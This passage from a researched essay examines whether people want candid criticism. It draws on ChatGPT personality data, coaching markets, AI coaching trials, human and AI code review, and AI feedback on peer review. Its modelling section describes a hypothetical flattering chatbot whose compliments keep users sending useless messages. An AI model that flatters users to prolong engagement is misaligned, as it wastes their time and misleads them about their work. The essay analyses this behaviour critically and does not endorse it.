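OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT's responses. The post investigates why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, and traces the habit to training for that personality, which OpenAI retired in March 2026. It gives no usage figure for the "candid" personality.

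The 2.5 per cent is a share of responses, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. It is also a poor measure of demand for criticism, because people may have picked Nerdy for the jokes. Its instructions told ChatGPT to be playful and enthusiastic as well as to promote truth and critical thinking.

Even a figure for how many people choose "candid" would not reliably show how many want more criticism. OpenAI said that all four original personalities met its standard for reducing sycophancy, which suggests that it meant the settings to change ChatGPT's tone rather than its judgments. Someone who picks "candid" may want a blunter tone without wanting more criticism of their work, and someone who keeps the default may never have seen the other options.

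### Comparing ChatGPT with its rivals

Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that people who opened Anthropic's Claude app in January 2026 spent an average of 34.7 minutes a day in it, the most of any app in Apptopia's data. Later in the year, Apptopia (2026) studied people who already used one chatbot and installed another. ChatGPT users who installed Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other combinations it studied, time spent in the original app didn't fall.

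Neither figure isolates the effect of candour, because the apps also differ in their abilities, prices and users. People who install Claude, for example, may want help with programming. Average time per daily user also leaves out everyone who has stopped using the app. Suppose 90 users spend 20 minutes a day with a chatbot and 10 spend two minutes, for an average of 18.2. If the chatbot's criticism drives away the 10 light users, the average rises to 20 even though the chatbot has lost a tenth of its users.

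### How a company could find out

A company could measure the effect of candour by randomly assigning users to two versions of the same model. One would behave as usual, and the other would point out the most serious fault in a user's work or reasoning whenever there was one. Both would need the same knowledge, speed, memory and warmth, and replies of similar length. Independent reviewers would have to check that the criticisms were true.

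The company should analyse new and existing users separately. Existing users are accustomed to a certain manner and may object to any change, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o overnight. New users have nothing to compare it with, so their behaviour would be better evidence of how people respond to candour itself. The company should also separate results by type of use, since a programmer may welcome criticism that someone describing a quarrel would resent.

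The test would need to be large and last for months. If half of users were still active after 30 days, OpenAI would need about 40,000 users per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Detecting a tenth of a point would take about four million per version. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so OpenAI could run either test. It would have to count everyone it assigned to each version, including those who changed the settings or left.

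OpenAI couldn't tell from return rates alone which version of ChatGPT served people better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have been the cause, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. To compare the versions, OpenAI would also have to ask people months later whether the advice had been good, and check whether they had fixed the faults ChatGPT pointed out.

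A third group of users could choose between the two versions when they signed up and switch at any time. Their choices would show how many people want candour when it is an explicit option, and how many keep it after their first harsh review.

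## What are people buying when they pay for coaching?

ChatGPT's users pay a flat fee or nothing, so we can't tell from OpenAI's revenue how much they would pay for criticism alone. Coaching looks more like a market for criticism, because coaches charge by the session to help people do better. But clients also get encouragement, regular appointments and someone to talk to, and their employer often pays.

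### The size of the market

Coaches worldwide earn an estimated $5.34 billion a year, according to the International Coaching Federation's *Coaching Industry Continues Global Growth with $5.34 Billion USD Revenue* (2025). The federation is a trade body that certifies coaches and promotes their services. It commissioned the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to run the survey behind the estimate, and most respondents were coaches. The estimate is about 17 per cent higher than the $4.56 billion in the federation's previous study, though the federation claims on the web page for its *Global Coaching Study* (2025) that revenue has almost doubled since 2023.

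Coaching cost an average of $244 an hour in 2022, according to the International Coaching Federation's *2023 ICF Global Coaching Study* (2023). Regional averages ranged from $114 in Latin America and the Caribbean to $277 in Western Europe. Executive coaches typically charge between $200 and $3,000 an hour, according to *$3,000 an hour* (Lazarus, 2025).

Coaches earn much less than these fees suggest. The average coach in the 2022 survey earned $52,800 a year from 11.9 hours of work a week, or about $85 an hour. Some of those hours presumably went to preparation or to clients who paid less. Jeffs (2026) reports in *The Coaching Industry 2025* that average earnings have since fallen to $49,283, so the market seems to have grown because more people are coaching, not because each coach is selling more.

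### Who pays?

In 2022, coaches said that 57 per cent of their clients had someone else paying for the coaching. Employers now sponsor nearly six in ten clients, according to the International Coaching Federation's *Coaching as a Strategic Advantage*. Coaches with more sponsored clients charge more, but they also tend to be more experienced and to work with executives, whose coaching costs more anyway.

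Employers often start the coaching too. In a survey of coaches reported in Harvard Business Review's *Realities of Executive Coaching*, more than half of engagements began when an organisation decided to get a coach for one of its executives. The executive then usually decided whether the coach was a good match and whether to keep meeting.

Under that arrangement, the buyer and the client can want different things. Suppose the lunch company survives, and the entrepreneur considers hiring a coach for its sales manager. As in the earlier illustration, there is a 40 per cent chance of a serious fault, criticism would cause $50 worth of pain, and praise would give $10 worth of pleasure. Fixing the fault would bring in $1,000, with $50 going to the manager as commission and $950 to the company.

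The company can expect to gain $380 from an honest coach (40 per cent of $950), which more than covers a fee of $244. It gains nothing from a flatterer. But the honest coach would bring the manager a $50 commission but also pain and lost praise worth $60, so the manager prefers the flatterer. If the manager decides which coach to keep, the company may pay for flattery.

Some demand for criticism is therefore demand for criticism of other people, as when companies require programmers to submit their code for review. This demand can support a profitable business even if the people being criticized would never have bought the criticism themselves.

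### How much of coaching is criticism?

The federation's definition of coaching doesn't mention criticism. It describes the coach's job as supporting the skills, resources and creativity that clients already have.

Coaches' accounts of why people hire them also put fault-finding well down the list. In Harvard Business Review's *What Can Coaches Do for You?* (2009), coaches gave these as the top three reasons:

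| Reason for hiring a coach | Share |
|---|---|
| Developing promising staff or helping someone into a new role | 48% |
| Acting as a sounding board | 26% |
| Dealing with behaviour that threatens someone's career | 12% |

The last of these comes closest to candid criticism, and is also the one an employer is most likely to request for someone else. The other two could involve criticism, since a good sounding board sometimes objects. Coaches may also do work they were not hired for. Only 3 per cent of coaches said clients frequently hired them to address personal issues, but 76 per cent had helped executives with such issues.

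Some senior people go to coaches for the truth. In *Executive Coaching at the Board and Senior Levels in Organisations*, Burger describes interviews in which executives said they no longer automatically got open and honest feedback in their position, and increasingly turned to outside coaches. This fits the evidence that colleagues withhold criticism. A chief executive's staff have more reason than most to stay quiet, which makes an honest outsider more valuable. But Lazarus distinguishes leaders who want a "truth-teller" from those who want a "thought partner", and doesn't say how many want each.

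In *Executive coaching in practice*, De Haan, Culpin and Curd (2011) found that clients considered a broad range of coaching techniques about equally helpful. The researchers concluded that coaches would do better to work on their empathy and their relationship with the client than to favour any one technique.

Coaches may also criticize in ways that surveys would not record. A coach who notices the gap in the lunch budget might ask, "What does a driver earn in a week?" and wait. The entrepreneur finds the problem without hearing the coach judge the plan, and might later describe the session as supportive.

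### Does coaching work?

People who pay for coaching seem to get more than company and comfort. The best evidence suggests that coaching helps them, though probably less than they think.

*What Can We Know about the Effectiveness of Coaching?* (de Haan and Nilsson, 2023) pooled randomised trials of workplace coaching, covering 2,528 people. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, which is the effect size *d* corrected for small samples.

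| Outcomes | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| All trials, corrected for publication bias | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Outcomes that clients reported themselves | 0.62 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| Outcomes that other people observed | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.43 |
| Objective measures | 0.89 | 0.25 to 1.53 |

Researchers and journals tend to publish successful trials and leave out failures, which is called publication bias. Correcting for the estimated number of missing failures cuts the average effect by almost half. Clients also reported about twice as much improvement as observers saw. The objective measures complicate this picture, but they come from only eight trials with 331 people, and the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

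The benefits of coaching vary widely. De Haan and Nilsson calculate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −0.19 and 1.38, so some coaching may have no effect or do slight harm.

These trials compare people who got coaching with people who didn't, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from criticism. They are also poorly suited to studying criticism. De Haan and Nilsson left out sports coaching, health coaching and mentoring because coaches in those fields direct and instruct their clients much more. Their analysis therefore wouldn't include a tennis coach who candidly tells a player that their grip is wrong.

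Teacher coaching involves more feedback, because the coach typically watches a lesson and then comments on it. Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan combined 60 studies in 2018 and found that coaching improved teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and pupils' achievement by 0.18. Large programmes had only a fraction of the effect of small ones. Here too, the comments came with demonstrations, encouragement and repeated visits, and schools rather than teachers usually decided to buy the coaching.

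### Advice that firms didn't buy

People can pass up valuable criticism for reasons other than disliking it. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues offered free management consulting to 66 large textile firms in India, and only 17 agreed to commit their managers' time. The consultants recommended basic practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Adopting these practices raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year.

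The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, while others didn't believe they would pay off. Owners have little reason to pay someone to look for problems they don't suspect.

In the earlier illustration, with a 40 per cent chance of a fault worth $200 to fix, an honest critic who charges $20 is worth $46 to the entrepreneur after the fee. But an entrepreneur who thinks the chance is only 5 per cent will value the same critic at −$3 and decline. The people who most overestimate their own work are therefore the least likely to buy criticism of it, even if hearing it would hurt them no more than anyone else.

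In the Indian experiment, consultants spent a month identifying problems at every plant, including those in the comparison group, then spent four more months helping the treatment plants fix them. The treatment plants' 17 per cent gain is measured against plants that received only the diagnosis. Being told what was wrong was evidently not enough for most of those plants, so a business owner might reasonably pay far more for criticism that comes with help.

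Alessandro Maffioli, David McKenzie and Diego Ubfal tested demand for business training in Jamaica and reported in 2023 that most business owners would pay something, but that demand fell sharply as the price rose. A coach's verdict on how someone runs their business is more personal than a class, so people's aversion to criticism could make demand for coaching weaker or more sensitive to price.

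### AI coaches

AI could make coaching almost free, and companies hope it will extend coaching to staff who could never have had a human coach. In May 2024, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack randomly assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one international education company, to a human coach, a chatbot on WhatsApp or a waiting list (*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, 2026). Both kinds of coaching were free and meant to take an hour a week for four weeks.

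Managers with a human coach reported more success with their two chosen goals than those on the waiting list (*d* = 0.63 and 0.75). The chatbot's effects were smaller (*d* = 0.20 and 0.22) and could be due to chance. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or larger, so the chatbot may have helped a little.

The difference in use was more striking. Twelve of the 37 managers with the chatbot never took up the coaching, compared with one of the 38 with a human coach. Four of the twelve asked for a human instead. Sessions with the chatbot lasted 18 minutes on average. The company paid for quite a few of the human coaching relationships to continue after the free month.

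None of this was a reaction to criticism. The chatbot followed a script about setting and reaching goals, and used generative AI to fit its questions to the conversation. It dated from early 2024 and was well behind current models. Busy managers may also have found it easier to ignore a chatbot than to miss an appointment with a person.

The trial also suggests that a client and an employer can judge the same coaching differently. De Haan and colleagues asked the managers' bosses to rate progress towards the goals too, where the managers allowed it. The managers' and bosses' ratings correlated at only 0.18 for one goal and 0.29 for the other.

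People seem keener on AI feedback when they are trying to learn a particular skill. *FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu et al., 2026) trained 12 people to lead group discussions by speaking to simulated participants. Six got AI feedback on their responses and six practised without it. Each group then saw the other version. Everyone ranked practising with AI feedback above practising without it, although one person would have preferred feedback from a human.

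The people who got feedback did not learn measurably more. They scored 0.63 out of 1 for using the right techniques, and the others scored 0.64, though 12 people are too few to establish that feedback made no difference. The feedback group also became less comfortable leading discussions, while the others became more comfortable. The feedback they wanted may have lowered their confidence, but they had also started out much more comfortable than the others, which may account for part of the change.

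Users' complaints can lead a product to criticise them less. An earlier version of the training made people practise a technique again even after they had passed, and one person asked why the feedback called for improvement when their answer was good enough. Jiang and colleagues later made the extra practice optional. That may have been the right decision, but a company that made many such changes could end up with a much gentler coach than it had planned.

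The kind of reflection that accompanies feedback also affects how useful people find it. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomly assigned follow-up activities to students who practised over five weeks. When students got AI feedback and reflected on individual things they had said, they rated the practice 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale than when they got no feedback and reflected on the whole session. Adding AI feedback to reflection on the whole session raised ratings by only 0.05 points. Students rated only 91 of the 171 practices, so the results may overrepresent those who were more engaged.

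Personal feedback can also teach more than general instruction. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that an AI coach's feedback improved all six skills it measured, four of them more than a training video did. People became less inclined to give advice or dismiss someone's emotions. People usually have to learn that they have such habits before they can break them, so this is some evidence that they can use an AI's criticism of how they treat others.

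But people in a trial may look at feedback because someone tells them to. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), novice counsellors could read AI feedback whenever they liked during a 20-minute practice, but the experimenter reminded them to after five and 15 minutes. Researchers would learn more about demand if they left out the reminders, counted how many people looked, and varied how candid the AI coach was, which these trials didn't do.

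### Putting a price on the criticism

A coach's fee covers everything in the session, so we can't infer from it how much the client values the criticism. Suppose the entrepreneur pays $244 for an hour with a coach and would have paid $300 for just the encouragement, the structure and the deadline of the next appointment. The entrepreneur would then book the session even if the criticism were worth −$56 to them. If the rest were worth only $100, the criticism would have to be worth at least $144 for them to book at the same fee.

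When an employer pays for coaching, the fee doesn't show that the session is worth at least that much to the client. The clients who paid for themselves, about 43 per cent in 2022, are more informative. Any criticism they got wasn't unpleasant enough to outweigh the rest of the session, and some of them probably came for it. To find out how many, a coach could offer two sessions at the same price, identical except that one ends with a frank list of the client's mistakes. The coach could then raise the price of the more popular session until clients split evenly, to estimate how much they value or dislike the criticism.

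## Do people pay for criticism of their code and research papers, and act on it?

People who pay a coach get encouragement and structure along with any criticism. Reviews of code and research papers offer much less companionship, and researchers can often see what an author did about each comment. Authors act on a good deal of this criticism, but employers, conferences and journals arrange most of it, and there is much less evidence that authors buy it for themselves.

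### How code review works

Suppose the lunch company now employs programmers, and one of them wants to change how its website calculates delivery charges. At most software companies, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The programmer makes the change in a separate copy of the code, which customers can't see.
2. The programmer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change into the live website.
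3. One or two colleagues read the new code and attach comments to particular lines. One points out that some customers will pay for delivery twice.
4. The programmer fixes the fault or explains why the code is right.
5. A colleague approves the change, and it goes live.

These are good conditions for criticism. Anyone who doubts the comment can check it by placing a test order. The comment is about a few lines of code, not the programmer's talent. Fixing the fault takes minutes before release, but missing it could lead to hundreds of refunds. Employers also require review, so asking for it doesn't look like weakness.

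Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird reported in 2013 that Microsoft's programmers and managers saw finding defects as the main purpose of code review, but that only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. More comments suggested ways to make working code clearer or tidier. Frequent, small reviews make each criticism easier to act on. At Google, Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues found in 2018 that half of reviews took less than about four hours, and that most changes needed at most one round of corrections.

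### Sitting near one's critics

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose whole team sat together got 23.9 per cent more comments on each program than those on split teams. Most of that difference disappeared when the offices closed. The researchers estimate from this change that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3 per cent, or about one and a half comments per program.

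The extra comments came only from teammates. Engineers who sat together also asked more follow-up questions and got feedback from a wider range of people. This fits the workplace evidence that awkwardness discourages people from asking for feedback. When women no longer sat near their teammates, they got feedback from 14.7 per cent fewer people per program, while the number for men hardly changed.

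The researchers also looked at what happened to engineers' work and careers:

- **Skill.** After the company required three days a week in the office, engineers whose teams sat together were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug. Only 3.5 per cent of programs had one, so this is a large improvement. New and younger engineers gained most.
- **Output.** The same engineers wrote 11.7 per cent fewer programs a month. The fall came from experienced engineers, who give most of the feedback.
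- **Quitting.** While the offices were closed, 1.2 per cent of engineers from teams that had sat together left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9 per cent from split teams. Other resignations, firings and layoffs didn't differ.

The extra feedback therefore doesn't seem to have driven people away, and may have made them more attractive to other employers. But sitting together changes more than how much feedback people get, so the criticism may not explain all of these effects.

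The company paid for the time senior engineers spent giving criticism, and the engineers who received it paid nothing. The study's closest evidence of what they wanted is their office attendance. Engineers under 29 were 37.6 per cent more likely than older colleagues to come into the office when their whole team was based there, and the difference was about half as large when some teammates were elsewhere. They may have come for the mentoring, their colleagues' company or both.

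### How often do programmers act on an AI's comments?

AI reviewers cost far less than senior engineers and can comment on every change within minutes. Programmers act on their comments much less often.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 early AI review tools on GitHub, a website where many programmers share code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined programmers' replies to CodeRabbit, one of the most popular AI reviewers. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study inside the appliance maker Beko, reported a much higher figure.

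| Study | What it counted | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Comments that led to a change in the code | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested replacements for code that authors adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Comments that authors accepted, among those they replied to | 36.4% | Not studied |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Comments that programmers marked as resolved | 73.8% | Not studied |

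The Beko figure isn't comparable with the others, because a programmer can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes closing a discussion from repairing the fault.

CodeRabbit's 36.4 per cent is also hard to interpret. Programmers replied to only about 9 per cent of its 332,693 comments, and they may have acted on some of the rest without replying and ignored others. The AI that sorted the replies had instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless the programmer agreed with the comment or brought in a colleague, which probably made rejections look more common.

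AI criticism can be useful even when people adopt little of it. In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and humans made 25,673. At the rates in the table, authors adopted about 14,600 of the AI suggestions and 14,500 of the human ones. But to find them, authors had to deal with about 73,000 other suggestions from AI, compared with 11,000 from humans. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

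The acceptance rate for CodeRabbit's comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. AI models have since become much better at programming, so these figures probably understate what current tools can do.

### The cost of false alarms

Programmers most often rejected CodeRabbit's comments because the fault they described didn't exist (43.3 per cent of rejections). Another 42.0 per cent were reasonable suggestions that clashed with the programmer's preferences or with a deliberate compromise. One programmer turned down extra error handling because the code was only a prototype.

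Even a fairly accurate reviewer can raise many false alarms, because most code it reads has nothing seriously wrong with it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on programs whose correctness the researchers had checked. The reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6 per cent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 per cent when also asked to explain and fix any faults.

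Suppose 10 of every 100 programs have a fault and the AI catches all 10. If it also rejects 16 per cent of the 90 sound programs, it raises about 14 false alarms, so more than half its warnings are wrong. A programmer who has wasted several afternoons on false alarms may reasonably stop reading the warnings.

But the people who judge a warning can also be mistaken. The researchers first counted some rejections as false, but the rejected programs turned out to have real defects. On 2,082 pairs of verdicts about correct programs, the false-alarm rates were only 3.7 and 5.9 per cent. Some of the comments that CodeRabbit's users dismissed may also have been right.

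*BitsAI-CR* (2025), a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, similarly reports that programmers' adoption of the company's AI reviewer depended more on its comments being right than on its catching every fault. ByteDance is describing its own product, but its account fits the independent evidence.

### Do programmers pay for AI review or switch it off?

In 2025, CodeRabbit advertised its main plan at $24 to $30 per programmer per month and was free for public projects. Most of the evidence comes from public projects, so it shows whether programmers use free AI criticism.

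Reading an AI reviewer's comments may cost a business more in programmers' time than the subscription does. If a programmer earning $60 an hour spends two minutes on each of 40 comments a month, that time costs $80. A free tool could therefore be worse value than an expensive one if it is wrong much more often.

None of these studies measured how many programmers switch AI review off. The closest figure comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that the AI reviewer had left no comments in 37.1 per cent of the 178 established projects that had one in their settings. Some of these projects may have abandoned the tool, while others may never have got it working. Lin and colleagues studied only projects that had mentioned CodeRabbit in more than 20 pull requests, so their figures leave out people who tried it briefly and gave up.

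The companies that sell these tools report much happier customers. One of them, Qodo, says that 81 per cent of users see better code, and that 80 per cent of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is on. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these figures with its finding that projects accepted 45.2 per cent of AI-written changes reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4 per cent of those reviewed only by people. But people may have skipped reviewing changes they already expected to reject, so the difference doesn't show that AI review caused the lower acceptance rate.

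Sun and colleagues found that comments were more likely to lead to changes when programmers had triggered the review themselves, which suggests that people act on criticism they have asked for. Short comments that included sample code were also more likely to lead to changes. These are correlations, and programmers may request reviews mainly when they expect to find something wrong.

### Criticising the critics

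Researchers who submit a paper to a journal or conference receive reviews from other researchers, who point out its faults and recommend whether to accept it. In late 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, used AI to criticise the reviews. The system looked for vague complaints, questions already answered in the paper, and rude remarks.

For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose half of about 45,000 reviews to be eligible for LLM feedback. An hour after submitting an eligible review, the reviewer received three or four suggestions on average. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see them, and the reviewer was free to ignore them. Each set cost about 50 cents to produce.

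Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, while 9.4 per cent of the comparison group revised theirs without it. The first figure leaves out some reviews that the AI rated as good enough already. At least 22.4 per cent of all the reviews chosen for feedback changed, so the feedback had an effect. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

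Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about a fifth of those they received. Conditions were favourable, since the suggestions were private, specific and early enough to use, and the system had removed petty ones. But most reviewers still didn't revise their reviews, perhaps because revising took time and brought them little benefit.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the conference's reviewers. On a seven-point scale, the reviewers rated their willingness to use such a tool again at 4.49, slightly above the neutral score of 4, and the feedback's constructiveness at 3.88, which is indistinguishable from neutral. Of the 51, 78.4 per cent said they had intended to revise their reviews and 56.9 per cent that they had done so.

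The second figure is twice the rate in the full experiment, so the survey probably attracted people who had taken the feedback seriously. Even they were lukewarm about it. Some said it dealt only with their wording, and one blamed "laziness" for not making changes.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. This seems to conflict with Finkelstein and Fishbach's finding that expertise makes people want criticism more. But experienced reviewers may have needed less help with wording, and the AI wasn't designed to offer new ideas about the paper.

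### An AI review for every paper

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave every paper that reached full review an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It checked each paper's argument, experiments and mathematics in separate steps, then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but didn't give a score or recommend acceptance or rejection.

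The organisers asked authors and reviewers to rate AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine measures. Their biggest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI overemphasised minor issues more, was more likely to make technical errors, and gave slightly more unhelpful advice.

Overall, 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 per cent didn't. Authors preferred them to human reviews by a wider margin than reviewers did, even though the authors were the ones being criticized. But authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers, and those who replied may not be typical.

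Nobody chose or paid for these reviews, so the ratings measure how people received the criticism, not whether they would have sought it. Only 13.8 per cent of the people judging the papers said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

### Paying for a check before submission

Authors can also pay for an AI review before anyone else sees their paper. The best-known service among economists is Refine, which looks for mistakes in a paper's reasoning, calculations and references. A single review cost $49.99 in May 2026, or $29.99 each in a pack of ten, according to Manusights (2026), a competitor. Manusights charges $39 for an AI review and $1,000 to $1,800 for one by a scientist in the author's field.

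These are asking prices, so they don't show how many people pay. *Refine (refine.ink)* (2026), an outside assessment, notes that the company doesn't disclose how many users it has and that nobody has published a systematic comparison with its rivals. But several of the top five economics journals are experimenting with Refine, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). Kling's *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled* reports that Cochrane, an economist, tried it on a booklet about inflation and ranked its comments among the best he had received in his career.

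Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that have already been refereed at top journals. If that is right, a $49.99 review pays for itself when fixing a problem is worth more than about $150 on average, which is a small amount for a paper that could affect someone's career.

But the author could also paste the paper into an ordinary chatbot, and Kling asks in *The Wrapper Model* whether Refine does significantly better. Suppose a chatbot the author already pays for would find problems in 30 papers out of 100, and Refine would find them in 33. The author would then pay $49.99 for a 3 per cent chance of finding an extra problem, which is worthwhile only if missing that problem would cost more than about $1,670.

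In an independent test, Alexis Akira Toda asked Refine, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to check four published papers in economic theory, each with a known error. None of the tools found a true error without substantial human guidance, according to Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). ChatGPT Pro did best. The result gives some reason for caution, but the test was hard because referees had missed these errors, and a tool could fail it and still catch more ordinary mistakes.

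### When does criticism of work sell?

One explanation for these results is that people want criticism when they can check it and act on it, and when they get it early and in private. The table shows how well this explanation fits the results.

| Case | Can the author check it? | Can the author act on it? | Private? | Early? | What authors do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human code review | Usually | Yes | No | Yes | Act on more than half of comments in open projects |
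| AI code review | Usually | Yes | Not in open projects | Yes | Adopt about a sixth of suggestions |
| AI feedback on conference reviews | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | About a quarter revise |
| Refine | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some pay, but nobody outside the company knows how many |
| Journals that charge for submission | Partly | Often | Mostly | No | Pay, chiefly for a chance to publish |

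Human code review fits this pattern, except that it isn't private. Colleagues can read every comment, and in open projects so can strangers. But everyone's code gets comments, so getting them is weak evidence about anyone's ability. Privacy probably matters more when asking for criticism sets a person apart.

AI code review is the main exception. It meets the same conditions as human review, but programmers adopt far fewer of its suggestions. Being able to check a criticism helps only if the criticism is usually right. Otherwise, programmers find the mistakes and trust later criticism less. Programmers rejected 56.2 per cent of CodeRabbit's comments about whether code worked and 56.7 per cent of its comments about whether code was easy to maintain, although the first kind is easier to check.

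Criticism can also come too early. ICLR's reviewers were more likely to revise their reviews if they had submitted them well before the deadline, but the programmer with the prototype didn't yet want the sound advice they got.

The explanation also leaves out how much a correction is worth. In the email-feedback experiment, people could check the criticism and act on it privately, but candid feedback didn't make their emails detectably better. A reviewer who finds a double delivery charge saves the lunch company much more than one who improves a complaint about headphones. In the earlier model, too, honest criticism beats flattery only when enough is at stake.

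### Finding errors and judging merit

Most of the evidence in this section concerns criticism that points out errors, such as telling the lunch entrepreneur that the budget leaves out wages. Less of it concerns candid judgments of merit, which might mean telling the entrepreneur that the business isn't worth starting even with wages included.

People can welcome help with errors and still want to make their own decisions. One ICLR reviewer who revised a review after getting AI feedback reported making "Some language changes, but not my decisions". CodeRabbit's users often rejected reasonable suggestions because they had already decided to do things differently. Authors who submitted papers to AAAI liked the AI reviews, but those reviews couldn't recommend rejecting their papers.

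In July 2026, Fourie found that 113 of 500 economics journals charged submission fees, including 68 per cent of the top 50 and 2 per cent of the bottom 50. Authors pay these fees because a favourable decision gets them published, so the fees don't show that people will pay for criticism itself. Authors who mainly wanted to know how good their paper was could ask a colleague for free.

Manusights comes closer to selling a verdict, because its $39 review also assesses whether a paper's findings are new and whether the paper suits the author's target journal. But it presents the review as help with getting past editors and referees. Buyers may want to know whether the paper is good, or only how to get it accepted.

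## Does reflection make people want more criticism?

Someone who buys a review to help get a paper accepted may wish a year later that the review had been harsher. Similarly, a chatbot user who enjoyed being praised may later wish the chatbot had been more critical. Researchers have tried several ways to find out what people want from AI after reflection. People do turn against advice that misled them, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would then choose a more critical AI.

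### How a choice can misstate what someone wants

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes what it sees, the user keeps going. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self will sometimes take over.

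The model describes feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a chatbot whose compliments keep people typing. Suppose each useful reply is worth 3 units to the lunch entrepreneur, and every reply, useful or not, takes up time worth 1 unit. After each useful reply, the entrepreneur has more to learn with probability *q*. After any reply, a compliment tempts them with probability *p* to send another message, whether or not they have more to learn. On average, they get 1/(1 − *q*) useful replies and *p*/(1 − *p*) useless ones.

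| Chatbot | *q* | *p* | Useful replies | Useless replies | Total replies | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More informative | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Flattering | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Very flattering | 0.75 | 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 13 | −1 |

If a company replaced the plain chatbot with either of the next two, conversations would double in length, but only one of the changes would help the entrepreneur, and the other would hurt them. An entrepreneur who foresaw that the very flattering chatbot would waste their time would stop using it altogether, so usage can climb for a while and then collapse.

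Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which choices are a poor guide to people's interests. One is when people accept the default. At four companies, 25 to 43 per cent of new staff had joined the retirement savings plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 per cent if the company enrolled them automatically. A chatbot's usual manner may likewise be popular partly because it is the default.

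The other four are complexity, lack of experience, marketing and delay, and they also apply to the lunch plan. A long review is hard to judge, and few people start enough businesses to learn which adviser was right. Companies advertise their chatbots as helpful. People feel the hurt of criticism before they benefit from it.

Beshears and colleagues suggest getting closer to people's real interests by making them choose actively, informing them first, asking them directly, or looking at what experienced people choose. They consider none of these methods ideal and recommend combining them.

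### Rating advice after seeing the result

One way to get a more considered opinion of advice is to ask people after they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a small Llama model to advise shoppers. They trained one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. Another AI model played the raters.

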